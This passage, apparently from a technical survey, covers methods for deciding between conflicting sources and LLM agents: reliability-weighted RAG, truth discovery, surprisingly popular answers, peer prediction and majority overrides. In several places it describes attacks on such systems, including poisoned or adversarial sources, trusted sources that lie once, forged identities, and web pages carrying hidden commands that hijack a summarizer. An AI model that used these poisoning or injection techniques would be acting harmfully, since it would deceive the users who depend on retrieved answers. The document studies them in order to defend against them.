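One test question was when season 8 of *Shameless* would return. Three of the six sources had nothing relevant, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A majority vote would produce 2018. But the two sources for 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.48, while the one source for 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

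Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, some honest and some adversarial. Honest sources were right 90 percent of the time and adversaries 10 percent. Each source covered about 60 percent of the questions. The system estimated the sources' reliability from 200 questions and was tested on 1,400. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B.

| System | 1 adversary | 4 adversaries | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
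|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| RobustRAG | 67.6 | 45.7 | 36.8 | 20.1 |
| Majority vote of sources | 74.0 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote with true reliabilities | 74.5 | 69.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities, even with seven adversaries among nine sources. Honest sources didn't have to outnumber false ones here because the simulated adversaries didn't coordinate. Each picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so two that answered the same question wrongly gave the same answer only one time in nine. The two honest sources usually agreed, so the loop could find them. Seven adversaries that always gave the same wrong answer would win the first vote and get the highest scores.

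Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on claims by two real politicians, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and on posts from a breaking-news account on X, which the researchers checked themselves. RA-RAG compared each claim with Google News results and estimated the politicians' reliability at 0.175 and 0.539, when the true shares of correct claims were 0.165 and 0.606. For the X account, it estimated 0.660 when the true share was 0.738. The researchers attribute RA-RAG's lower accuracy on individual posts from this account to a shortage of other coverage, and they expect the same difficulty with specialized topics. A source that reports correct news first is therefore hard to score, because there is little other coverage to compare it with.

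### A correct source that looks unreliable

The loop measures agreement and treats it as accuracy. In the invented example below, sources A, B and C share some misconceptions and D is always right.

| Question | Truth | A | B | C | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
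| 5 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Actually right | | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agrees with majority | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | |

Judged by how often each source agrees with the vote, A is perfect and D is no better than a coin toss. With two possible answers, RA-RAG's formula becomes 2ŵ − 1, which gives A a weight of 1, B and C 0.67 each, and D zero. The next vote produces the same answers as the first, so the loop stops with D, the only reliable source, excluded from the vote.

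*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found this inversion in real data. Thirteen agents answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Six were variants of one weak Llama model, with accuracies of 43 to 49 percent, and four belonged to a stronger Qwen family, with accuracies of 76 to 83 percent. A majority vote was right 62.4 percent of the time, but the Dawid–Skene method was right only 50.0 percent of the time. Its answers matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8 percent of the questions. It also tended to rank weaker agents above stronger ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between its ranking and the true one. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same method was right 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for a majority vote.

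Berti-Equille's remedy divides each agent's vote by the number of agents built on the same base model, so the six Llama agents together count as about one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6 percent without using any verified answers. A version that looked for shared mistakes, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's copy detector does, failed when the dependent group was the majority, because the group then determined which answers seemed correct and its members appeared to make no mistakes.

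Discounting a group also discards its votes when it is right. In randomly chosen smaller pools where the largest family was also the most accurate, the discount lost to a majority vote on MMLU 84 percent of the time. Where the largest family was weaker than the rest, the discount won 98 percent of the time. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that might tell these situations apart using only the answers, but neither did so reliably, as one would expect from the two-worlds argument.

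### What a few verified answers can repair

Suppose an editor looks up questions 3 and 4 in the invented example and fixes their answers at "yes" and "no". A now scores 4 of 6, B and C score 3, and D scores 5, which gives weights of 0.33, 0, 0 and 0.67. D now outvotes the others on question 5, which nobody checked, and the loop settles on the correct answer to all six questions. Checking questions 1 and 2 instead would have changed nothing, because the majority already had them right.

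This repair worked because the editor verified a third of the questions and chose disputed ones. In Berti-Equille's experiments, fixing up to 20 percent of the answers inside the loop changed accuracy on the other MMLU questions by at most 0.1 percentage points. Each verified answer was only one observation per agent among many unverified ones.

Scoring the agents on the verified answers alone worked far better. With 20 verified questions, picking the agent with the best score gave an accuracy of 80.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 71.1 percent for the method that discounts groups. Even five verified questions were enough to do better than that method. However, the test used 13 agents that could answer any question. Among 100 websites that are each right 60 percent of the time, about eight would get all five questions right by luck, and most websites will never have addressed the verified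 questions.

A system can also collect verdicts as it runs. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, raise a source's score when its documents contribute to a correct answer and lower it when they contribute to a wrong one. The size of the change depends on how much the document influenced the answer. The verdict comes from user feedback or, where one exists, an answer key. The system ranks documents by

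(1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

where the developer chooses α. In a simulation with six sources of varying quality, this improved performance by 10.7 percent over a system that ignored reliability.

A lone dissenter can earn a good score because the score depends on verdicts rather than agreement. But the verdicts may reflect a consensus. In the early 1980s, most doctors would have marked an answer wrong if it blamed bacteria for ulcers. No single administrator can alter the public record on this system's blockchain, but the record doesn't show whether the feedback was right.

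### Giving the record to a language model

Models don't dependably use a source's history when a developer describes it in the prompt instead of computing weights from it. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the histories of two sources moved Qwen3.5-27B's answers by only about 0.7 percentage points, even when the model could correctly identify the more reliable source if asked. Other models that were equally good at identifying it responded much more strongly to the swap. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability.

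In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking an open OpenAI model to judge trustworthiness for itself raised its score on questions about common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) confirms that models also accept false claims more readily from apparently credible sources, which a forger can exploit. Software that keeps the track records and calculates the weighted vote outside the model avoids both problems.

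### Sources that earn trust and then lie

Attackers can exploit a source's good record. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* (Tahmasebian et al.) describes adversaries who answer some tasks honestly to pass as normal workers and lie only on the tasks they want to corrupt. If a source has been right 95 times in 100, one lie lowers its measured accuracy only to about 0.94, and the lie has already had the influence of seven weaker sources. A hacker who takes over a trusted account gets the same influence without having to build a record, a risk that Hwang and colleagues acknowledge for RA-RAG, which updates its scores only periodically.

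Attackers can also exploit methods that give more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the consensus. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) computed the false ratings that would do the most damage, accounting for how each rating would affect the workers' weights. These ratings substantially increased the methods' errors even when they came from only 10 percent of the workers. One of the paper's defenses splits the workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages, so a few attackers can corrupt only a few groups.

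Another precaution is to check each message as well as its sender. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes this for groups of language-model agents and argues that accumulated violations will expose an agent that turns malicious. That may work against an agent that lies repeatedly, but an agent that tells only one well-chosen lie won't accumulate violations.

A more exact defense limits what a source can do with its reputation. Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* considers systems that suggest films or books to a user based on other people's ratings. Their algorithm records how much each rating changed the prediction for that user. Once the user has rated the item, the algorithm checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse. The harm a rater could do on the next item can't exceed the good that rater has done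 so far, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. An attacker with n fake identities can therefore do at most c in total net damage.

Under this rule, a source earns no credit for repeating what the system already predicts, so an attacker can't build a reputation by copying an encyclopedia. A dissenter who turns out to be right earns a lot of credit. To apply the rule to factual questions, someone would eventually have to establish the answer. The rule also limits only net damage, so a source that has helped with 100 small questions could still use all its credit on one dangerous lie.

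The limit also wastes information from honest raters, because newcomers have little influence until they prove themselves. Resnick and Sami show that the loss from each honest rater grows with log(n/c), and that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order. If c is 1, preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand roughly doubles the loss. If the number of identities is unlimited, a system can keep the guarantee only by ignoring everyone.

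### Forged and discarded identities

A track record is useful only if the system knows that a new report comes from the source that earned it. Lu and colleagues register each source's owner under a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one, so an impostor can't gain a newspaper's reputation just by copying its name and layout.

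A signature shows that the sender holds a key, not that the report is true. The key may be stolen, and a liar with a bad record can register a new identity. Charging for registration or giving newcomers little weight discourages this but also affects honest newcomers. An anonymous whistleblower who uses a new identity for safety gives up any earlier record.

### Different subjects

A source can be excellent on one subject and poor on another. Suppose a medical website has an accuracy of 0.95 on medicine and 0.60 on sport, and half its articles are about each. Its overall accuracy is 0.775, which gives it a weight of 1.24. With that weight, it outweighs three sources with an accuracy of 0.60 on either subject, when it should outweigh seven on medicine and none on sport.

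Some truth-discovery methods therefore estimate the correct answers and each source's expertise in each subject at the same time, as *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This leaves fewer verified answers behind each score. If 200 verified answers cover 20 subjects evenly, each score depends on ten answers, and a source with an accuracy of 0.60 has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least nine of them right. A developer can reduce such flukes by pulling each subject's score toward the source's overall score, though this also hides some real differences between subjects.

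### Sources without a record

Most dissenting pages on the web come from sources that the system has never scored. One option is to start each new source with a cautious estimate and let evidence change it. For example, a system could treat every newcomer as if it had already been right on six of ten questions:

estimated accuracy = (6 + correct answers) / (10 + checked answers)

After 20 correct answers out of 20, the estimate is 0.87. The source needs 70 correct answers in a row to reach 0.95.

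The starting estimate can also depend on the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's relevance by a reliability value for its type. On 120 health documents, this raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. They assumed that each document's metadata correctly identified weak sources, but a forger has a strong incentive to falsify that metadata.

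A stricter form of weighting is to admit only approved sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can trust a curated collection but won't find an answer to every question in it, while an open search finds material of uneven quality on almost anything. A curated collection keeps out Germain's hot-dog page, but also any correct report that first appears somewhere obscure.

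In the ulcer debate, any of these starting estimates would have favored the established specialists over Marshall, who was still a trainee.

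## Using what sources predict about each other

Most dissenting sources have no track record, and a system may have only one question to judge them by. But people who know that a common belief is wrong usually also know that it is common, while people who hold the belief tend to expect little disagreement. Asking respondents to predict each other's answers can therefore reveal a well-informed minority, even when the correct answer is unknown.

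### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they remembered it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

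The method asks each respondent for an answer and for a forecast of how the others will answer. It then picks the answer that is more common than the average forecast, which Prelec and colleagues call the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose 60 percent of people say yes, but the average forecast was 75 percent:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 75% | 25% |
| Actual answers | 60% | 40% |
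| Difference | −15 points | +15 points |

"No" wins with only 40 percent of the vote. The rule can also select the majority's answer. Most people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and their share was larger than the group had predicted, so that answer won.

### Why the right answer beats its forecast

Suppose everyone knows how people would vote in each case: 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes if it weren't. Nobody is certain which case is real, so the forecasts fall between 60 and 90 percent. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, about 60 percent say yes, which is below the average forecast, so "no" wins. If it is the capital, about 90 percent say yes, and "yes" wins because it exceeds the average forecast. A majority says yes either way, so a simple vote doesn't show which case is real.

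The proof for two possible answers follows the same reasoning. People vote according to their evidence, so an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false. Each forecast is a weighted average of those two vote shares, which makes the average forecast too low for whichever answer is true. The theorem assumes that

- the group is infinitely large
- everyone reasons by Bayes's rule
- everyone knows how probable each answer was beforehand and how people would vote in each case
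- each person's private evidence is independent of the others', given the truth
- at least some people vote for the wrong answer.

Confidence ratings can't replace the forecasts. Prelec and colleagues demonstrate this with simplified versions of the two questions, in which all respondents reason perfectly:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
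| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of "yes" | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are the same for both questions, so the two-worlds argument applies to any rule that uses only these, but the forecasts differ.

With three or more possible answers, several of them can beat their forecasts. A more general formula gives each answer k the score

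V(k) = share who vote for k × Σ F(k→i)/F(i→k)

where F(k→i) is the share of votes that supporters of k forecast for answer i, and the sum covers every answer i, including k itself. In the Philadelphia example, people who say no forecast 5/7 of the votes for yes, while people who say yes forecast only 1/7 for no. "No" scores 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2 and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8. The formula favors people who foresaw the disagreement over people who didn't.

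### One dissenter in a small group

The guarantee for an infinite group can fail badly with ten people. Suppose a common view has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and each person has a 15 percent chance of dissenting if it is wrong and a 5 percent chance if it is right. When one person in a group of ten dissents, perfect reasoners would on average forecast that about 8 percent of the group dissents. The actual share is 10 percent, so the rule picks the dissenter's answer. By Bayes's rule, however, that answer has only a 32 percent chance of being right. In a group of 1,000, the share of dissenters would be close to either 5 or 15 percent, and the rule would almost always be right.

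New ideas cause a different problem. People who have never heard of a theory will forecast almost no support for it, so a single supporter will be enough to exceed their forecasts. Marshall's bacterial theory might have passed this test in 1983, but so might nearly any eccentric theory with one supporter.

### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Students and others answered questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which respondents also rated their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

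The improvement was largest for state capitals, where the rule made 48 percent fewer errors than the majority. But every question in that test was about the largest city in a state, a type of question especially likely to produce a popular wrong answer. On general knowledge questions, it made 14 percent fewer errors. The predicted vote on most of those questions was close to even, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

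The art results show how a vote can count the same information many times. Everyone knew that expensive artworks are rare, so most people guessed low when they didn't recognize a work. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10 percent of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, only about 25 percent of the votes were enough to call a work expensive.

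If the available evidence is itself misleading, the rule returns the answer that best fits that evidence, which may be wrong.

### Missing and faked forecasts

Web pages rarely predict what other web pages say. A page that begins "Many people think the capital is Philadelphia" does show that its author knows the common answer. But conspiracy theorists also like to point out that most people disagree with them, and a forger can easily add such a sentence.

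Attackers can do more damage by faking both votes and forecasts than by faking votes alone. Suppose 90 honest people answer a question, 80 percent of them correctly say yes, and on average they forecast that 70 percent will say yes. Ten attackers then vote no, which lowers the share for "yes" to 72 percent. If the attackers also forecast 70 percent, "yes" still wins. If they forecast 100 percent instead, the average forecast rises to 73 percent and "no" wins, even though 72 of the 100 respondents voted yes.

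To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum. It scores people's forecasts for accuracy and their answers by the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted votes. Honest answers give the best expected score. This may deter respondents who want a high score, but an attacker who only wants to change the answer can ignore the scoring.

### Using correlations instead of forecasts

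When the sources are language models, software can ask them thousands of questions and record how often each pair agrees, without needing an answer key. If two models agree on 80 percent of questions, one model's answer can be used to predict the other's. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses these agreement rates in two kinds of algorithm.

One kind, Optimal Weight, is a weighted vote that uses the logarithmic weights described for sources with known accuracies. When the accuracies are unknown, one version of it estimates them from the agreement rates. On yes-or-no questions, two models with accuracies x and y and independent errors agree with probability

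xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 58 percent, and 2 and 3 on 56 percent. If all three are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90, 80 and 60 percent, respectively.

The other kind, Inverse Surprising Popularity, was developed in response to a failure of the classic rule. In an example by Ai and colleagues, two models are always right on yes-or-no questions and two others guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. Because the two accurate models always agree with each other, the agreement rates predict 2.33 votes for the right answer. The classic rule rejects that answer because it gets only two.

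The inverse rule calculates how many votes an answer would be expected to get if every model had answered differently. In the tied vote, the right answer got two votes, more than the expected 1.67, so it wins. In this example, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5 percent of the time, and the classic rule is right 75 percent of the time.

Ai and colleagues argue that the classic rule corrects biases that are common among people but weaker in language models. Their method suggests another explanation. Because they shuffle the answer options, the agreement rates show how often two models pick the same option but not which answers tend to be popular. A person's forecast that most people will say "Philadelphia" contains this missing information.

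On yes-or-no questions, the inverse rule is equivalent to adding the expected votes to the actual votes instead of subtracting them. It therefore favors answers from models that often agree with other models. It can overturn a narrow majority, as in another of the paper's examples, where four models that are always right beat five that guess. But the formula implies that a lone dissenter can never win against two or more models that agree with one another at least half the time. Optimal Weight can let a lone dissenter win if the dissenter's estimated accuracy is high enough.

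### How much the correlations help

The main theorem compares the rules by advantage. For a majority vote, an answer's advantage is its number of votes minus N/K, where N is the number of models and K the number of options. The other two rules each subtract their own expected number of votes instead. If the models' errors are independent and every model is at least as good as chance, the right answer's average advantage is at least as large under the inverse rule as under a majority vote, and at least as large under a majority vote as under the classic rule. Ai and colleagues extend the result to questions of varying difficulty. A larger average advantage doesn't guarantee more right answers, since a rule could pick the right answer by a wider margin on easy questions and still get more of the close ones wrong.

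The table shows the percentage of right answers from GPT-4o and three smaller models from Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft. The task in UltraFeedback is to pick the better of two responses, and the task in ARMMAN is to predict whether women in India will listen to the next call from a maternal health service. The two versions of Optimal Weight that work without an answer key had identical scores.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
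|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Optimal Weight | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over a majority vote are consistent but small, and the 1979 Dawid–Skene method achieves much of the same improvement. On MMLU, Optimal Weight corrected 1,821 of the majority's errors and introduced 659 new ones. On UltraFeedback, the classic rule did better than expected, beating a majority vote in 15 of 16 model combinations, so real models probably don't fit the theorem's assumptions closely.

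A harder test used 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17.2 percent of these, the inverse rule on 18.7 percent and Optimal Weight on 24.8 percent. Using correlations between the models recovered some correct minority answers, but even the best method was wrong on about three-quarters of the questions.

### Peer prediction

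Peer prediction scores a source by how much its answers reveal about the answers of others. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply it to web pages in a system called Truthful Text Summarization. It works as follows:

1. The system randomly splits the retrieved pages into two groups. A language model summarizes each group and breaks the summary into short claims.
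2. The model checks whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims from the other group. A page's author therefore can't choose the claims that determine its score.
3. The system scores each page by comparing its positions with those of the other pages.
4. It drops pages that score below a threshold and writes the answer from the rest.

The score is how often two pages take the same position on the same claim, minus how often one page's position on a claim matches the other's position on a different claim. The system averages this difference over claims and pages.

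Peer prediction differs from rewarding agreement because it subtracts the rate of agreement on mismatched claims. Two pages that contradict every claim always agree on matching claims, but they agree just as often on mismatched ones, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true and two independent pages are each 90 percent accurate, they agree on 82 percent of matching claims and 50 percent of mismatched ones, so their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

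Jiang and colleagues tested this difference with four pages that contained a command to treat every claim as false. A scoring rule based on majority agreement scored these pages above 0.92, higher than the truthful pages, and only 9.5 percent of the final answers were right. Peer prediction scored the four pages close to zero, and 74.2 percent of the answers were right.

### When honesty pays

For two pages that take a position on every claim, the expected score is

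2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂

where π is the share of claims that are true. A page's informativeness, η, is its probability of supporting a true claim minus its probability of supporting a false one. Both pages in the example have η = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

An author who misreports what they learned can only lower their page's η. For example, reversing a quarter of the positions halves it. If the benefit of being included outweighs the effort of checking facts, then with enough claims, honest reporting does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than writing without checking. If the chance of inclusion rises linearly with the score, honest reporting can be strictly best with as few as three claims, provided the expected reward is at least worth the effort.

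These results assume that claims are independent of each other, that pages' positions are independent given the truth, and that the other pages are informative on average. If the last assumption fails because the other pages tend to support false claims, their average η is negative, so an honest author's page has a negative expected score and the author would do better to lie.

The fixed-threshold version may also need very many claims. On Natural Questions, truthful pages scored about 0.106 on average and the threshold was 0.06. With these values, the paper's bound requires roughly 6,000 claims to guarantee that a truthful page passes 95 percent of the time. The case for using the system on ordinary summaries therefore depends on the experiments.

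### Results for web summaries

For each question, Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to create seven pages. Four were full paraphrases of a correct passage and one was a short correct summary. The other two were false, and one also contained hidden commands. The table shows the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions and ClashEval, a dataset that covers subjects such as news and drugs.

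| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Summary with an instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Summary rewritten from claims with majority support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Peer prediction | 72.3 | 77.1 |

All three methods that did worse begin by putting every page into one prompt, where the hidden commands can affect the whole summary. The correct pages outnumbered the false ones five to two, so reading each page separately and taking a simple vote might also have worked well, but the comparison didn't include that method.

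In a smaller test with 43 questions and mostly real web pages, peer prediction was right 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for the best alternatives. It was much better at detecting hidden commands than ordinary falsehoods. The page with hidden commands scored 0.021 on average, while the false page without commands scored 0.047, almost as high as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049.

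### Copies and coordinated lies

With any method based on correlation, copying can look like accuracy. Suppose two sources are copies of one that is right 60 percent of the time, and a third, independent source is right 90 percent of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third source on 58 percent of yes-or-no questions. The formula for agreement rates then gives estimated accuracies of 100 percent for both copies and 58 percent for the independent source.

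Ai and colleagues tested groups that contained a strong and a weak model from each of two families, and their methods beat a majority vote. But no group had more than two models from the same family, so the test doesn't cover a majority made up of near-copies, such as the group of Llama agents that skewed the Dawid–Skene method's results in Berti-Equille's experiments.

Peer prediction has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-copies violate their independence assumption and suggest removing them first. Their own truthful pages were paraphrases of one passage, so removing copies thoroughly would have eliminated most of the agreement that produced the high scores.

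Pages that coordinate on a lie can also score higher than honest pages. Two pages that tell the same false story both support its claims and contradict the true ones. If half the claims come from the false story and half are true, the two pages agree on all matching claims and on half of the mismatched ones, so they score 0.5. The two honest pages that make independent mistakes score 0.32. The four pages in the experiment were easier to detect because they contradicted everything.

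A page isn't penalized for adding a fact the others don't mention, because the system treats their silence as taking no position. A page that contradicts ten others fares much worse. Jiang and colleagues write that if ten sources say A and one says B, the relationships between the sources give no reason to favor B. They suggest weighting sources by reputation so that a highly regarded dissenter can outweigh the rest, but this again requires the system to know something about the dissenter beforehand.

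## Overturning a majority on the strength of the evidence

A system that examines the evidence for each answer can accept a lone source's answer over the majority's, even if that source has no track record. Doing so can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, so the system's value depends on how often it does each.

Most experiments on such systems concern votes among answers that language models wrote, usually to mathematics or exam questions. The models' errors in these tests are unintentional, whereas someone may have written a retrieved web page to deceive. Few factual questions can be checked as directly as a mathematical answer, which a program can often verify. The method of scoring overrides still applies to retrieved documents, and it is still impossible to select an answer that no source supplied, but the success rates probably don't carry over.

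### Counting rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call any replacement of the majority's answer an override. An override that turns a wrong answer right is a rescue, and one that turns a right answer wrong is a regression. Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / cases

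Suppose one method overrides the majority on ten of 100 questions. It corrects five wrong answers, replaces two right answers with wrong ones, and swaps one wrong answer for another on the remaining three. A different method overrides the majority on only three of the 100 questions and corrects all three. Both raise accuracy by 3 percentage points, but only the first loses any right answers.

Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics problems. Each model answered each problem 16 times, and its most common answer was the majority vote. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge of those answers would have corrected fewer than half of the vote's errors.

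A retrieval system has the same limit when its search misses the only correct page, though a new search might find it.

### Further reasoning, programs and a second model

Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses to each problem and overrode the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The responses came from further reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from a second model. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for each level of agreement. The figures for a second model are averages over three pairs of models.

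| Origin of the eight responses | At least 5 agree | At least 6 | At least 7 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further reasoning by the same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs by the same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

When the vote was wrong, further reasoning seldom overturned it. At least five of the eight new responses agreed on a different answer in only 4.5 percent of these cases, and on the original mistake in 31 percent. In 60 percent, no answer got five votes.

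Programs did better. Requiring six agreeing programs instead of five cut regressions from 0.67 per 100 cases to zero, while rescues fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. But these numbers are small. When the rule required all eight programs to agree, the overrides came from only eight different problems, so the absence of observed regressions doesn't mean there is no risk.

Running the programs seems to matter. In a smaller test, Ma and Zhang took one model's programs and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. But a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem if the model mistranslates the question into code.

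A more accurate second model can do as well alone as it does by overriding a weaker one. Overrides by Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6 to 83.6 percent, but a vote among Qwen's eight responses was right 84.0 percent of the time, so including the weaker model's 16 answers did not improve accuracy. Similarly, a system with access to an authoritative record should consult it directly instead of using it to correct a poll of weaker sources.

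### Why an accurate checker can do harm

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that if a check replaces one vote in an odd-sized panel, it can change the outcome only when the margin is a single vote. A check that counts as one vote therefore can't overturn the majority when only one of 11 sources dissents, however reliable the check is. To do that, it needs a weight that reflects its accuracy, as in the weighted vote for sources with known track records.

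Cases decided by one vote are also unusually hard. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven model judges assessed 600 pieces of code. Their majority was right in 65.3 percent of the one-vote splits and 85.5 percent of the other cases. Replacing one judge with the result of running some tests raised accuracy in the one-vote splits by 5.8 percentage points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

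Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, found a checker that was right 87 percent of the time overall but only 36 percent in one-vote splits. Replacing a vote with the checker's verdict lowered accuracy in those splits by 24.5 points. There were only 14 such splits, but the example shows why a developer should measure a checker's accuracy on disputed cases, where its verdict counts.

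### Using the course of a debate

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in how a debate unfolds that the minority is right. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions separately, then debated for two rounds. They ended up split 2 to 1 on 686 questions (39.1 percent), and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5 percent).

The researchers described each debate with 22 features:

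- Ten describe behavior, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers there were at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which scored each side's reasoning and noted, for example, whether the minority had found a logical error.

A classifier called LightGBM then estimated the probability that the minority was right. LightGBM builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The system overrode the majority only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The researchers compared this system with a GPT-4o judge that read the whole debate and picked an answer.

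| Method | Rescues | Regressions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots that it shares with the debating models. The counts suggest that the judge also overrode the majority too readily. Before anyone examines the debate, the odds that the minority is right are 175 to 511, so an override needs evidence that favors the minority by a factor of at least about 2.9. The judge sided with the minority in 40 percent of the cases where the minority was right and in 18 percent of the others, a factor of only 2.2. It had some ability to tell correct minorities from incorrect ones, but not enough to justify 164 overrides. Minority Sentinel's figures were 22 and 1.8 percent, a factor of nearly 13.

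The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. The best single threshold for all the datasets gave a gain of 1.08 points. Results also varied by subject, with 11 rescues and no regressions on school mathematics, but seven of the nine total regressions on science and engineering questions.

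He and colleagues leave conflicts between retrieved documents to future work. A web page doesn't take part in a debate, so most of the behavioral features would be missing, though agents that each read one document could debate on its behalf. A forger can easily imitate the remaining features by presenting new arguments and claiming to have found an error in the accepted view. Even without a forger, six of the nine regressions happened because a mistaken minority behaved much like a correct one.

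### Comparing arguments where they diverge

A model may judge better when it has a narrower question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* introduces AgentAuditor, which splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree. A model then compares the branches only where they separate. In one example, the majority's answer was wrong. The auditor found that one branch had mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another had added a person who wasn't in the problem.

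On a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor kept 97.3 percent of the correct majority answers and recovered 65.4 percent of the correct minority ones. An ordinary model judge kept 89.6 percent and recovered 6.7 percent. At these rates, AgentAuditor is more accurate than a majority vote if the minority is right in more than about 4 percent of the cases where either side is right. For the ordinary judge, that threshold is about 61 percent. However, the ordinary judge recovered 73 percent of correct minority answers on a second, harder set of problems. AgentAuditor's model was also specially trained on examples in which popularity was a poor guide to correctness.

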